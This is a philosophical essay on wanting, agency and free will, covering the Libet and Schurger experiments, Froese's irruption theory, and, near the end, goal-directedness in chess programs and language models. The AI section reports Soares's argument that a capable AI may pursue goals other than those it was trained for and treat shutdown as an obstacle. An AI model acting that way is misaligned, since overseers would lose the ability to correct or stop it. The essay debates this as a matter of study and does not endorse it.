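Even if Byrnes is right about where the intuition comes from, it could still be true. One of his readers made this point about a similar account by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, arguing that it shows how the feeling of free will could be an illusion, not that it is one. Byrnes also argues that the feeling doesn't match real unpredictability. A Geiger counter seems to him like a mere mechanism, although its clicks are as random as radioactive decay. Homer Simpson seems alive even in a repeat of an old cartoon, where he does exactly what he did last time. This is good evidence that the feeling is a poor detector of randomness. But people might still contain something that no earlier event determines, whether or not they can feel it.

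Homer Simpson is an awkward example for Byrnes too, because a viewer who knows the episode by heart expects no surprises. Byrnes distinguishes the concept of vitalistic force from the feeling of surprise, so he can say that the viewer goes on applying the concept out of habit. We would then need to know when people apply it. The same reader pointed out that gambling machines are unpredictable but don't seem alive, whereas an ox pulling a plough is alive and fairly predictable. Byrnes could say that gamblers attribute their surprises to hidden machinery. But he says only that people adopt whichever model seems most plausible to them, and he gives no rule for predicting which one that will be. The chasing experiment is also a problem, because people detected the pursuit more easily when the pursuer's path was more direct.

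Another reader doubted that expecting surprises could produce the sense that something is alive. Byrnes had recently watched a vet put down his dog, and said its life force seemed to evaporate within seconds. The reader suggested that this was because Byrnes's whole model of the dog's mind had stopped being useful. Byrnes answered that most people see a cockroach running across the floor as alive and trying to hide, but probably not as having emotions or beliefs, so the sense of life doesn't seem to require a fuller model of a mind. He accepted that this sense usually involves goals as well as surprise.

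An experiment could help here, using a thermostat imagined by the same reader who brought up the ordinary one. It keeps a room within a certain range of temperatures but varies the temperature unpredictably inside that range. Its actions would be hard to predict but their overall result would be easy to predict, so Byrnes's definition implies that people should be more inclined to say that it wants something than to say the same of an ordinary thermostat. Waytz and his colleagues would expect this too, but they would also expect a stronger effect in people who had a reason to predict the temperature, even if everybody found it equally surprising.

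### The half that is easier to test

Byrnes concludes that vitalistic force corresponds to nothing outside the observer's mind. This is reasonable for the unpredictable half of his definition of wanting, but much less so for the predictable half. A mouse that moved at random would reach the cheese in ten moves about once in 4,000 attempts. If a real mouse reaches it in ten moves nine times out of ten, and still gets there when somebody moves the cheese or puts a box in the way, that reliability is a fact about the mouse and doesn't depend on what observers expect.

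In *Vingean Agency*, Demski (2022) describes a concept much like Byrnes's and names it after the writer Vernor Vinge. Suppose Bob thinks that Alice knows everything he knows and more. He can't predict her moves, but he can predict that they will serve her goals. If Bob learned enough to predict her every move, she would no longer have this kind of agency from his point of view. Demski knows how ants find the food in his house, so to him they have very little Vingean agency, although he usually finds it simpler to assume that they will find the food.

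A commenter replied that useful concepts often become unnecessary to someone who knows every detail. A physicist who tracked every molecule in and around a helium balloon could predict its rise without the concept of density, but the helium would still be less dense than the air. Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, considers a similar comparison with temperature and accepts that someone might define Demski's kind of agency rigorously.

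Powers's cursor experiments suggest that only the unpredictability in this agency depends on the observer. A being that could predict every movement of the subject's hand would not find her unpredictable, but it would still find that she kept the cursor on target against thousands of different disturbances, and that she stopped doing so if someone covered the cursor. Heider and Simmel's triangle would fail this test. It would have gone round a coin in its path on the glass plate only if Heider or Simmel had moved it round.

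Byrnes has a different reason for thinking this is not enough. Suppose someone brainwashes a man into wanting paperclips above all else. The man may pursue them so cleverly that nobody can predict his methods, which would give him agency in Demski's sense. Yet most people would say the brainwashing had taken away his agency, because the want is not really his own. Byrnes thinks they say this because they expect a person's own wants to have no earlier cause.

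They might instead object to the kind of cause. Suppose a man comes to love paperclips after years of collecting them. His want also has a cause, but he formed it through his own experience and could have changed his mind. Byrnes doubts that anyone can state this difference precisely, since even telling people the truth can change what they want. He may be right, but the problem is how to tell which wants are a person's own, and the brainwashed man wants paperclips even if that want is not his own.

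### Is the Active Self just the person?

Several readers thought Byrnes was denying something obvious. One asked who wants things, and answered, "Me of course." He argued that if the Active Self is whatever does the wanting, saying it doesn't exist comes dangerously close to saying "I don't exist". Another reader replied that the Active Self is only one part of the self. Byrnes defines the Active Self as an entity that carries vitalistic force and uses it to get what it wants. He accepts that many other things people mean by "self" are real, and said he was not trying to settle what the self really is.

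This answers the worry about existence, but not the whole objection. Byrnes also says that "I want to go to the zoo" cannot be part of an account of what is really going on in the brain. He would replace it with "the idea of going to the zoo is motivating". But the idea has to motivate somebody, and if it leads her to look up the opening times and catch the bus, it seems natural to say that she wants to go. His replacement reads more like an explanation of her wanting than a reason to deny it. He himself acknowledges that the intuitions he rejects generally point at real phenomena.

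Other readers looked for an Active Self and could not find one. One was astonished that anybody thinks of themselves in this way. Another described watching ideas arise, something rank them, and the best one happen, with nothing deciding in between. Byrnes accepts that people differ, which is partly why he dropped the word "homunculus". But he thinks that anyone who believes in willpower must also believe in something that exercises it.

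These differences count against the idea that we directly observe a self that makes our choices, and so does people's disagreement about where that self is. Most of Byrnes's readers feel that they make their decisions in their heads, but the Roman poet Lucretius placed the mind in the middle of the chest. If Lucretius felt his decisions happen there, he can't have been sensing the activity of his brain. People could still be right that they make choices, just as he was right that he had a mind.

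## A finger moved at will

Byrnes traces the belief in uncaused choices to the way people picture the Active Self, but such choices might still exist. Trivial choices are a good test of whether they do. When a woman reaches for her coffee, her thirst and its smell help explain why she does it now. But if she agrees to bend a finger at some point in the next minute, she has no reason to prefer one second to another, so her will alone may seem to pick the moment.

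Libet, Gleason and colleagues studied movements like this in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act* (1983). Students sat in a reclining chair and watched a spot of light travel round a screen once every 2.56 seconds. They let it go round once, then flexed their fingers or wrist whenever they felt like it. Afterwards they reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. The researchers also described this experience as an urge, an intention or a decision, but the students usually settled on "wanting" or "urge".

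Meanwhile, electrodes recorded the activity of the forearm muscles and the brain. Earlier researchers had found that a slow change in voltage at the scalp, called the readiness potential, comes before movements people make in their own time. Libet and colleagues averaged 40 movements at a time to measure it. When the students reported no planning, the readiness potential began about 350 milliseconds before they became aware of wanting to move. The gap varied but was never less than about 150 milliseconds. When they had planned some of the movements, the gap was about 800 milliseconds. The results come from only five students, but each attended at least six sessions and also practised timing faint pulses on the hand.

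Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can start a voluntary act before the person is aware of any decision. Many people went further and called conscious choice an illusion. Closer to Truth's *Libet's Mind Time* describes how the experiments became famous as evidence for determinism, although Libet did not accept everything that others inferred from them. He thought people still had time to veto the movement after becoming aware of the urge.

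The timings show when the students noticed that they wanted to move, but the wanting may have started earlier. The experiments on cocaine and hidden faces suggested that something very like wanting can affect what people do without their noticing, so the early brain activity could be part of the wanting. Three of the students reported that a few of their movements had surprised them.

The timings also do not show that the movement was inevitable once the readiness potential began. Libet and colleagues averaged only recordings that ended in a movement. If the voltage often drifts in the same way and then drifts back without a movement, their average left out those occasions. Even if awareness had come first, this would not have proved that the choice was uncaused, since the awareness could have had earlier causes too.

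### Noise that reaches a threshold

In 2012 Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene proposed that the readiness potential is mostly a by-product of random fluctuations. In their model, a quantity x represents how close the brain is to triggering the movement. At each small step of time Δt, it changes by

Δx = (I − kx)Δt + noise,

where I is a weak, steady push that comes from having agreed to do the task, and k is a leak that pulls x back down. The person moves when x reaches a threshold. Suppose that I is 0.1, k is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.3. Without noise, x would settle at 0.2 and she would never move. With noise, x wanders around 0.2 until a run of upward fluctuations happens to carry it to 0.3.

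Noise can produce a smooth build-up because of how researchers take the average. Suppose a player tosses a coin repeatedly, adding 1 for heads and subtracting 1 for tails, and stops when the total first reaches 3. The total is always 2 one toss before the end, always 1 two tosses before, and lower still on average further back. If many such games are lined up by their last toss and averaged, the total climbs steadily towards the end, although no toss affected the next one.

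Schurger's team tested the model by interrupting people with a sound at unpredictable moments and asking them to press a button at once. If the model is right, people should respond fastest when noise has already brought them near the threshold. *Free Will and Neuroscience* reports that a slow drift in voltage came before the fast responses. The drift began well before the sound, so it could not have been preparation for it. The paper also describes a later study that found a readiness potential before decisions that involved no movement. If the model is right, the brain commits to moving much later than it seemed from Libet's results.

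But "random" in this model means only that the model does not predict the noise. A computer that simulates the model normally produces the noise by following a fixed rule. Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, points out that fluctuations in the brain remain correlated with later ones, unlike a series of separate coin tosses. The model would fit the recordings equally well whether all the fluctuations in a real brain have complete physical causes or some have none.

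The model also describes a very unusual sort of choice. The students decided to take part for their own reasons, and that decision pushed them towards moving. Noise determined only when they moved, which they had no reason to care about.

### The unmoved mover

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm argued in 1964 that when someone acts freely, the person causes the action, rather than any event inside the person. "Each of us, when we act, is a prime mover unmoved," he wrote. Suppose a man shoots somebody. If earlier events made him do it, including beliefs and desires he had not chosen, Chisholm thought he could not have done otherwise and was not responsible. If nothing caused the shot, it was an accident, and he was not responsible for that either. When the woman moves her finger, an event in her brain sends a nerve signal that makes the muscle contract. On Chisholm's view, she causes the event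 in her brain, though she may know nothing about brains, and nothing causes her to cause it.

Chisholm asked how the woman's causing the brain event differs from the event simply happening. He could say only that in one case she caused it and in the other she didn't, and he added that it is just as hard to say what it means for one event to cause another. But an experimenter can test whether one event causes another by changing the first, and it is not clear how to test whether the woman caused the brain event. The philosopher C. D. Broad had already noticed a further difficulty, which applies to the finger. The woman was there for the whole minute, so if she, and not some change in her, is the entire cause, nothing explains why the finger moved at the twelfth second.

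In *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), Helen Steward makes a broader argument that does not depend on moral responsibility. When a cat jumps onto a wall, it settles whether it will jump at that moment. If determinism is true, the state of the world long before there were cats had already settled this, so no cat has ever really done anything. Steward thinks many animals plainly do things, and concludes that determinism is false.

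Steward's agents are whole animals, physical beings whose powers depend on how their bodies are organised, and she claims only that the past does not determine everything they do. Even Chisholm's view does not require a soul, and he later considered the possibility that a person is a microscopic particle somewhere in the brain. Driesch's entelechy, by contrast, could have been both immaterial and entirely predictable.

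Compatibilists, who think an action can be both free and determined, reply that the past settles what the cat does only through the cat. It looks at the wall, wants to be on top of it and jumps. If it had not wanted to, it would have stayed on the ground. On this view, a person acts freely when her action depends in the right way on her own wants and reasons, however those arose. Steward would say that if determinism is true, the cat is just a place where earlier events have their effects, and settles nothing. The two sides disagree about whether a question must still be open for the cat to settle it. Observing cats will not resolve this, because a determined jump could look just like an undetermined one. But the compatibilist seems to have the stronger case, because if physicists discovered that determinism was true, it would be strange to conclude that no cat had ever jumped onto a wall.

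Undetermined choices also raise a problem of control. Peter van Inwagen imagined God repeatedly returning the world to its exact state just before a decision and letting it run again. Suppose the woman bends her finger at the twelfth second in 500 out of 1,000 replays. Her wants, beliefs and character were the same at the start of every replay, so nothing about her explains why she bent it in some and not in others. Steward answers that the woman needs only the power to hold back at that moment, not the power to act against all her reasons. This makes undetermined action less alarming, but still nothing explains why the replays differ.

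This hardly matters for the finger, because the woman intended to move at an arbitrary moment, and a moment set by chance is arbitrary. But if the same sort of chance determined whether the man fired his gun, he would seem less in control of the shot than if his own reasons had determined it.

### Motivation as a source of noise

The cognitive scientist Tom Froese has tried to show how something besides physical causes could affect behaviour, and how scientists could detect it. Froese (2023), in *Irruption Theory*, begins with three axioms:

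1. Motivational efficacy: motivations, as such, affect the physical processes that produce an agent's behaviour, which Froese calls its material basis.
2. Incomplete materiality: nobody can measure how they do so.
3. Underdetermined materiality: the material basis does not completely determine her behaviour.

The words "as such" mean that the motivation must have an effect itself, not through a brain state that stands in for it. The first axiom comes mainly from our experience of acting for reasons. The second comes from observing bodies, since someone who examines a brain finds cells and signals but never a wish. The third axiom denies that physical causes determine everything, which removes the conflict there would otherwise be between the first two.

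Froese then proposes that the more motivated an activity is, the less its material basis determines it. He calls the extra unpredictability irruption, from a Latin word for bursting in. He adds three theses about the living body to explain how this unpredictability could help anyone act.

The irruption thesis is that the body is physically incomplete in a way that leaves it open to motivation. The scalability thesis is that the body can amplify tiny irruptions until they affect behaviour. Froese borrows Jonas's example of a cone balanced on its tip, which the slightest nudge will topple. He also appeals to chaos, in which minute differences grow until they change a system's whole course. Some such amplification is necessary because he accepts that irruptions must usually be extremely small, since people would presumably have noticed larger ones.

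The attunement thesis has to explain why the woman's finger bends, rather than her knee, when she wants to bend her finger. Irruptions only loosen whatever the body is doing and cannot steer it. The body's habits, history and surroundings then guide it into something suitable. Froese's main model for this is a network of simple units that push and pull on one another. Every so often, something resets all the units to an arbitrary state. The network settles again, and connections between units that are active together become stronger. After many resets, the network tends to settle into states that satisfy more of its constraints at once. Froese suggests that irruptions could supply the resets.

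Supporters of free will who appeal to noise need to explain why the noise belongs to the agent and does not just happen in her head. Schurger and several colleagues made this point in 2021, and Froese offers irruption as the answer in *Irruption and Absorption* (2024). He proposes that the noise that triggers the movement increases because the person is exerting her will. In his view, we can widen the range of things we might do, but we do not directly control which of them we do.

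### Chance or a second ingredient

One of the paper's reviewers could not tell what an irruption was supposed to be. The argument from the axioms seemed to require non-physical motivations that act on the body, yet much of the paper read as if irruptions were random events with no cause. The reviewer wrote that if motivations caused irruptions, we would expect irruptions to reflect those motivations and so not be random. Froese replied that irruptions are not random and that the concept does not appeal to dualism. He said they look random to someone who knows only the body's past physical states, but they occur when motivation is more involved.

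This answers only part of the objection. If irruptions come when a person is more motivated, their timing is not random, but their effects still have no direction. On Froese's account, an irruption from wanting coffee and an irruption from wanting tea could disturb the person's brain in the same way. Her habits and the position of the cups would then determine where her hand goes, and her wanting coffee would not in itself explain why she got coffee. Driesch's entelechy, by contrast, was supposed to choose which events to release.

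Cea (2023), in *On motivating irruptions*, makes a related criticism, though he is sympathetic to Froese's aims. He agrees with Froese that earlier theories failed because they explained behaviour by some overall property of the brain, which would have the same effects whether or not it was a motivation. He then argues that the network has the same fault. It becomes better organised because of its resets, its tendency to settle and its memory, none of which has to involve a motive. So Froese has not shown how behaviour can be undetermined without being a matter of luck. Froese had told his reviewer that it makes no difference to the computer models whether the noise has a deterministic source. This seems right, but it means the models cannot support the claim that motivation supplies the noise.

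Cea proposes treating motivations as causes at their own level of explanation, beginning with the basic feeling of being alive. A pleasant calm might incline an animal to stay as it is, and anxiety to act. This gives the motive a direction, which irruptions lack. But he doesn't explain how the feeling moves the body if physical causes are already sufficient, so he still has the problem that led Froese to irruptions.

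Froese has since put the demand behind his theory into a "participation criterion". In *Making meaning matter with irruption theory*, Froese, Karelin and Ikegami hold that behaviour directed at an end must in principle be measurably different from behaviour that is not, and that the difference must not consist of anything physiology already explains. Their example is Sid, a man who climbs a hill because he wants to. If a process in his brain is enough to make him climb, they argue, his wanting to climb plays no part in causing it.

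Froese's 2026 restatement, *Quantifying What Is Efficacious Yet Not Observable*, applies the criterion to every theory of how mind and brain are related. Each theory must specify what measurable difference the mind's effect makes. Froese proposes that brain activity becomes less predictable when the mind has an effect, and he now uses "irruption" for the part of the unexplained variation that comes from the mind.

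The demand for a measurable difference is reasonable, and the experiments on salt-hungry rats meet it, since researchers could change what the rats wanted and measure the results in their brains and behaviour. The additional demand is much less reasonable. If Sid's wanting to climb is a process in his brain, then whatever that process does, his wanting does. His wanting still helps cause the climb when we explain the climb by that process, just as a torpedo's steering still turns it when we explain the turn by its circuit. Froese denies that a desire is the same thing as its material basis, because a desire can succeed or fail and he thinks its material basis alone cannot. But the dial in the draughty house was a physical setting, and the room failed to match it. He could reply that this failure did not matter to the thermostat, and supporters of self-production would say that such a failure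 does matter to a living thing. That is a reason to look for wanting in organisms, but not to look outside their physical processes.

### Entropy in the brain

Froese's evidence mostly concerns entropy in the sense used in information theory, which measures how uncertain an observer should be about what comes next. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit per toss, and a coin with two heads has none. Researchers can estimate something similar from brain recordings. Froese cites findings that entropy is lower in dreamless sleep than in waking life and higher under psychedelic drugs. Brain activity also varies more when people classify sounds they can barely hear, and its entropy rises when they keep track of more features at once. He takes these as signs of greater motivation. Big Think's *Consciousness may be more than the brain’s output* quotes him as saying that "effort of all kinds" goes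 with increased entropy production in the brain.

He has also looked for the effect between people. According to the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology's page about his research, *Tom Froese*, results so far suggest that when two people are involved in what they are doing together, their brain activity may briefly fall out of sync. Researchers often expect involvement to improve coordination, so predicting a disordering effect is at least distinctive.

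The drug studies are weak evidence for a link with motivation. *The entropic brain today* describes an experiment in which 28 volunteers took 25 milligrams of psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms. The entropy of their brain activity and the drug's effects on their experience both peaked about two hours later. One milligram made no difference. The increase had a known physical trigger, and there is no obvious reason to think the volunteers were trying harder at anything. Froese himself has warned that such measures may fail to distinguish greater awareness from a greater effect of the will.

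For the finger, the most relevant evidence may count against Froese's view. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018) had people wait for a visual target and let them skip the wait whenever they chose, while in other trials they told them when to skip. If self-initiated action makes the brain less predictable, brain activity should have varied more between trials before the freely chosen skips. Instead, it became more uniform, and more so than before the instructed ones. The researchers suggested that reduced neural noise might be the main precursor of self-initiated action. Froese could reply that variation between trials differs from entropy within a recording, and that obeying an instruction is motivated too. But he would then need to specify in advance which measure should rise, and in which task.

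### A fixed rule that looks like a coin

Even if entropy did rise reliably with motivation, it would not show that physical causes had left anything open. Take a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly apply the rule

x → 4x(1 − x),

which mathematicians call the logistic map. Starting from 0.2, it gives 0.64, 0.92, 0.29, 0.82, 0.59, 0.97, 0.11, 0.40 and 0.96. Each number completely determines the next.

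Suppose an observer cannot see the numbers, only whether each is above or below one half. Her first ten readings are below, above, above, below, above, above, above, below, below, above. If the process had started at 0.201 instead, the first nine readings would have been the same, but the tenth number would have been 0.45, which is below one half. However long she watches, her record will not help her guess the next reading. Each reading gives her one full bit of new information, as a coin toss would.

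The reason is easier to see if we write x as sin²(πθ), with θ between 0 and 1. Applying the rule then doubles θ and drops any whole-number part. In binary, this deletes the first digit after the point and moves the rest one place to the left. The reading is "above" when the first two digits differ and "below" when they match. So each step brings in one more digit of the starting value of θ, and for almost all starting values those digits are as patternless as coin tosses. The observer cannot predict the readings without knowing the later digits, even though they were there from the beginning.

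The entropy can also rise without anything undetermined entering the system. If we replace the 4 in the rule with 3.2, x soon alternates between about 0.51 and 0.80. Every reading is then "above", and the entropy is zero. Changing the 3.2 back to 4 raises the entropy to one bit per step. In a brain, a change in arousal, blood flow or the strength of some connections might have a similar effect, and effort could easily change all three.

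Froese suggests estimating irruption in practice by how surprising recordings of the brain and body are, given past recordings. Someone who applied this method to the logistic map would find the maximum surprise possible for a reading with two possible values, even though the map has no motives. His scalability thesis adds to the difficulty because it relies partly on chaos to amplify irruptions. The logistic map is a standard example of chaos, and it produces unpredictable readings without any irruptions to amplify.

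Something similar may happen when people think. *An information-theoretic foreshadowing of mathematicians’ sudden insights* reports that mathematicians' observable activity becomes less predictable just before a sudden insight, when they are presumably trying hard. It explains this with a simple model in which a hidden quantity, representing their understanding, becomes less stable as the insight approaches. In the model, a measure of surprise averages 0.86 just before an insight and 0.75 at other times. The hidden quantity could be an ordinary brain state that nobody has measured.

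This shows that we should expect raised entropy if the will makes an undetermined contribution, and also if the instruments miss some physical causes. It does not prove that brains are deterministic.

### What could tell them apart

If the entropy that goes with effort shrank as researchers recorded more cells, or recorded them in finer detail, unmeasured causes would be the natural explanation. If it stayed the same however much they measured, Froese's view would become more plausible, though an unmeasured variable could still be responsible. Froese and colleagues say that an appeal to ends is justified only as a last resort, where the immediate physiological cause of a change "is absent or at least has not been observed". The logistic map shows why those two conditions need separating, since the digits that determine the observer's next reading exist even though she never sees them.

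Researchers could also vary how much people care about a task while keeping their arousal, movements, attention and the task's difficulty the same. If entropy still rose when people cared more, the rise would at least be linked to motivation rather than to something that usually accompanies it. A compatibilist could accept that result too, because she thinks caring more is itself a change in the brain.

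The strongest evidence would come from events whose probabilities physics already gives. Froese and colleagues point out that, on some interpretations of quantum mechanics, not even the previous state of the whole universe determines the result of a measurement. But the theory fixes how often each result should occur. If motivation never altered those frequencies, quantum mechanics would already account for all the noise. Derk Pereboom raised a similar problem for agents like Chisholm's. If they are free to choose which undetermined events occur in their brains, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for their choices always to match the physical odds.

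So an experimenter would need to find microscopic events in neurons that happen more or less often than the neurons' physical state predicts, with a larger discrepancy when the person tries harder. Nobody has found any. Finding them would show only that trying makes the brain noisier than physics allows. To show that the person's will moved her finger, the experimenter would also need to find that the discrepancies differ according to which finger she wanted to move.

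## Chess programs and language models

Each step of a chess program's computation follows from the one before, so nobody can attribute its moves to an undetermined will. Even so, a player who has just lost her queen to it may say that it wanted the queen and wants to win. She can't predict its next move, or she would play as well as it does, but she can predict fairly confidently that it will checkmate her. Byrnes found the same pattern in the mouse and the coffee drinker.

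In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares (2023) takes talk of what a chess program wants seriously. He equates the program's winning however its opponent moves with an ability to steer the board into checkmate. For Soares, a system wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. He makes no claim about its inner states or whether they resemble a person's feeling of desire, so Searle could call this as-if wanting without contradicting him. Soares gives the example of a blender, which he credits to Yudkowsky. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, we might start to talk about its goals.

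The definition is close to Nagel's plasticity and persistence. Soares also thinks that the ability to complete long tasks in the real world, such as a large and novel engineering project, is more or less the same thing as wanting in this sense. Nobody can foresee everything that will go wrong in such a project. A system that switched to a new target whenever it met an obstacle would never finish, so one that does finish must keep returning to the same target. Soares was answering people who said that language models had turned out not to want very much, at a time when the models were poor at long tasks.

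Soares also argues that a system need not pursue what its makers trained it to pursue. Early humans wanted things like good meals, warm nights and the admiration of friends, which at the time led to descendants. An alien watching them might have thought that they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, but people later invented birth control. Soares expects a capable AI system to pursue a similar mix of things that went along with success in training. An attempt to shut the system down would then be another obstacle to getting those things.

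Yudkowsky and Soares repeat the definition in *Resources for Chapter 3*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and add that an AI system may or may not have human-style desires or feelings. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a response on the blog Computational Complexity, says that in their view AI has no wants of its own, although we can reason as though it did. This overstates their view, since they leave the question open.

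One reader of Soares's post denied that a chess program wants to win. If its opponent turns the board over, swaps some pieces or refuses to move the program's pieces for it, the program does nothing to stop her. The reader then posed a dilemma. If the program doesn't want to win, a system can make excellent plans without wanting anything. If it does, knowing that a system wants something helps us very little to predict what it will do in the real world. *Chess bots do not have goals* explains why training would not change the program's indifference. Many different aims would lead to the same legal moves, and only a few of them would also lead a program to interfere with its opponent. Training on legal moves does not favour those few, and any part of the network that modelled the room around the board would waste computing power.

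Another reader replied that the program wants to win within the space in which it operates. This seems right. The torpedo can follow a ship that dodges, but it does nothing to stop a sailor from removing its battery. A system with a goal in Soares's sense can overcome only a certain range of obstacles, and anyone who attributes a goal to it should specify that range. The dilemma is a good reason not to infer from skill at chess that a program would resist shutdown. A reply to *Chess bots do not have goals* points out that it is a weaker reason for confidence about systems that learn from a much wider range of situations.

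### A target that changes with the prompt

A language model learns to predict text, and companies usually train it further to follow instructions in the text it is given, called the prompt. Suppose a woman asks a model to plan the cheapest wedding it can, then starts a new conversation and asks for the most expensive one. It will probably help with both, and suggest ways round any obstacles she mentions. It does not seem to want weddings to be cheap or expensive.

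Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected that Soares was moving from one meaning of "wanting" to another. If "wanting X" means proposing good ways to get X when someone asks for X, then language models already want things, but whoever writes the prompt controls what they want. Arguments that AI systems are dangerous depend on a kind of wanting that people can't control or test for. Christiano agreed that more powerful systems are more likely to want things in this second sense. But he thought this would happen because training rewards them in many different situations, not because their tasks are long. Such training would lead them to pursue reward or something correlated with it. Models were already getting better at long tasks without showing such wants, so he thought Soares should be changing his mind at least a little.

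Soares's definition provides part of an answer, because it concerns whether a system keeps to a target, not who chose the target or who can change it. He also states that the target may differ from the one people asked for. A reader with similar views separated the question of whether the ability to complete long tasks goes with wanting from the question of whether people will be able to see and control what the systems want. This reader agreed that a system that wanted only what its prompt specified would be very safe, but said it would still want something.

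Soares had also argued that reality is too large and chaotic for anyone to write a complete plan in advance. A biologist can't list what to do after every possible result of every experiment, so her plan has to include somebody who will look at the results and think again. Another reader didn't see this as a problem, because the biologist could ask a model what to do next after each result. In that case the biologist keeps the goal in mind throughout, and the model doesn't need to want anything from one question to the next.

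Engineers can replace her with a short program that puts the goal into the prompt, carries out the model's suggestion, reports the result and prompts it again. The whole arrangement then keeps returning to its goal, even if the model handles each prompt as new. The thermostat is similar, since its metal strip does not keep a room warm on its own. Whether "the AI" wants something can therefore depend on whether we mean the model or the whole arrangement.

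A target that a prompt can change may still be a want. Powers's subjects kept the cursor on the middle row because he asked them to, and a different request would have given them a different reference value. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that many human wants come and go. She compared them to a business that makes apple pies while they are profitable and closes when they aren't, without trying to keep itself going for ever. Someone with such a want overcomes obstacles while it lasts but doesn't try to preserve it. So for Soares's remark about shutdown to hold, a system must both persist against obstacles and keep its target even when its instructions change.

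Another reader tried to make the dispute testable. He predicted that AI systems would be able to write novels as good as typical published ones, and was 85% confident that, if they could, systems about as tool-like as OpenAI's GPT-4 could do it. Someone objected that nobody knows how to measure whether a system is tool-like, and that the distinction between tools and agents is confused in the same way as the distinction between living and non-living things. The objection seems too pessimistic, because an experimenter can test for persistence without first deciding what life is.

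### Two explanations of one path

Suppose something can move around a grid, one square at a time, in four directions. It always starts at the left-hand edge and goes straight to an exit on the right. It may be seeking the exit, or it may just be repeating this route. Watching a hundred more identical runs won't show which, because both hypotheses predict the same moves.

So the experimenter builds a wall across the route, with the nearest way round two squares up. The walker goes up twice and then carries on to the right. To allow for slips, let each hypothesis give a probability of 0.9 to the move it favours, and divide the remaining 0.1 equally among the other three, which makes about 0.033 each. Something that seeks the exit should go up, so the first hypothesis gives each of the two detour moves a probability of 0.9. Something that repeats its route should keep pushing to the right against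 the wall, so the second gives each of them 0.033. If slips are independent, the evidence from the two moves is

(0.9 / 0.033)² ≈ 27² = 729.

The evidence favours "seeks the exit" over repetition by about 730 to 1. Someone who first thought repetition was 100 times as likely should now think seeking the exit is about seven times as likely as repetition.

This calculation compares only two hypotheses. A walker that repeats its route but steps upwards whenever it is blocked would also have gone up twice, and so would one heading for a lamp above the exit. The experimenter could test these possibilities by making the lower way round shorter or by moving the lamp. Even then, she would know more about what the walker steers towards than about how it steers. It might search a map for the shortest path, follow a scent from the exit or look up its position in an enormous table, and she could tell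 these apart by watching it only where they led to different moves.

The detour is not evidence about experience. Each move has a probability of 0.9 under both "it seeks the exit and longs to get there" and "it seeks the exit and feels nothing", so the likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses is 1 to 1, however many walls are added.

### Putting a number on it

In 2024 Matt MacDermott and colleagues based a measure of goal-directedness on the same idea. As Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, describe it, a system is directed towards a goal to the extent that we can predict its choices well by supposing that it is optimising for that goal. A simplified version of the calculation asks how much better this supposition does than a random guess, which gives each of the four moves a probability of 0.25. If the walker always makes the single best move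 and we predict it with certainty, the gain is log₂ 4 = 2 bits per move. If it makes the best move nine times out of ten, and we use the probabilities above, the average gain is

0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.25) + 0.1 × log₂(0.033/0.25) ≈ 1.4 bits.

For a walker that moves at random, no such supposition beats guessing, so the score is 0.

A system may score low because it isn't trying or because it isn't able to do better. To distinguish these causes, Tom Everitt and colleagues (2025) estimated what a language model can do, worked out the best it could achieve with those abilities, and compared this with what it did. Suppose a model gets each of two steps right 80% of the time when it faces them separately. If it makes full use of its abilities, it should complete a task that needs both steps about 64% of the time. If it succeeds only 32% of the time, it is achieving half of what it could. *A Behavioural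 and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Everitt's team found that goal-directedness in language models differs measurably from performance and carries over from one task to another. But a shortfall like the one in this example could also mean that the model is bad at combining the steps, which is another limit on its abilities.

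Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no such measure can be objective. They imagine a mouse in a maze with no cheese. No move can get the mouse any cheese, so every move is equally good and MacDermott's measure always gives 0. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a system cannot be directed towards something it cannot affect. But a mouse that methodically searches every corner for cheese that somebody has taken away does seem to be after cheese, like Scheffler's cat at the empty mousehole. The measure compares the mouse's moves with what would work in the real maze, but the mouse's expectations about the maze are what matter.

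Rajcic and Søgaard's broader objection concerns how finely to describe a goal. The mouse might want this particular piece of cheese, any cheese or just something to eat. It might stop wanting the cheese if it had to wait to eat it, or if somebody replaced it with cream cheese. When two mice compete for the cheese and watch each other, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and the calculation can quickly become too large to carry out. They conclude that a score measures how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

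This is partly right, since the 730 to 1 ratio depended on which two hypotheses the experimenter thought of. But once she had stated them, the walker's moves determined the ratio, whichever answer she preferred. Many of the questions about cheese also have answers, which she could find by offering the mouse cream cheese. If no test could separate two descriptions of the mouse's goal, there may be no fact about which is right, as with the thermostat and the candle. Some goals would then be indefinite, but they would not depend entirely on the observer.

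### A language model in a maze

Arghal and colleagues tried to find out what a language model expects by looking inside it. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI has published so anyone can examine its internal workings, in 300 mazes. They wrote each maze as text, with one symbol for each square. The mazes ranged from 7 by 7 squares to 15 by 15, and from completely open to very dense. The model was given the whole maze and chose one step at a time, after some reasoning in words. It had ten attempts at each maze.

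In open mazes all the model's steps were the best available, but in the densest mazes only 67% were. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the exit, did not significantly change the model's performance, though a model that only repeated memorised routes should have done worse.

The researchers also put keys in some mazes. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the exit every time. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted steps were toward it. In another set of mazes with two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it, the model took the key in 67% of runs. It reached the exit 71% of the time, compared with 76% when there was no key. With only about a hundred pairs of runs, that difference could easily be chance.

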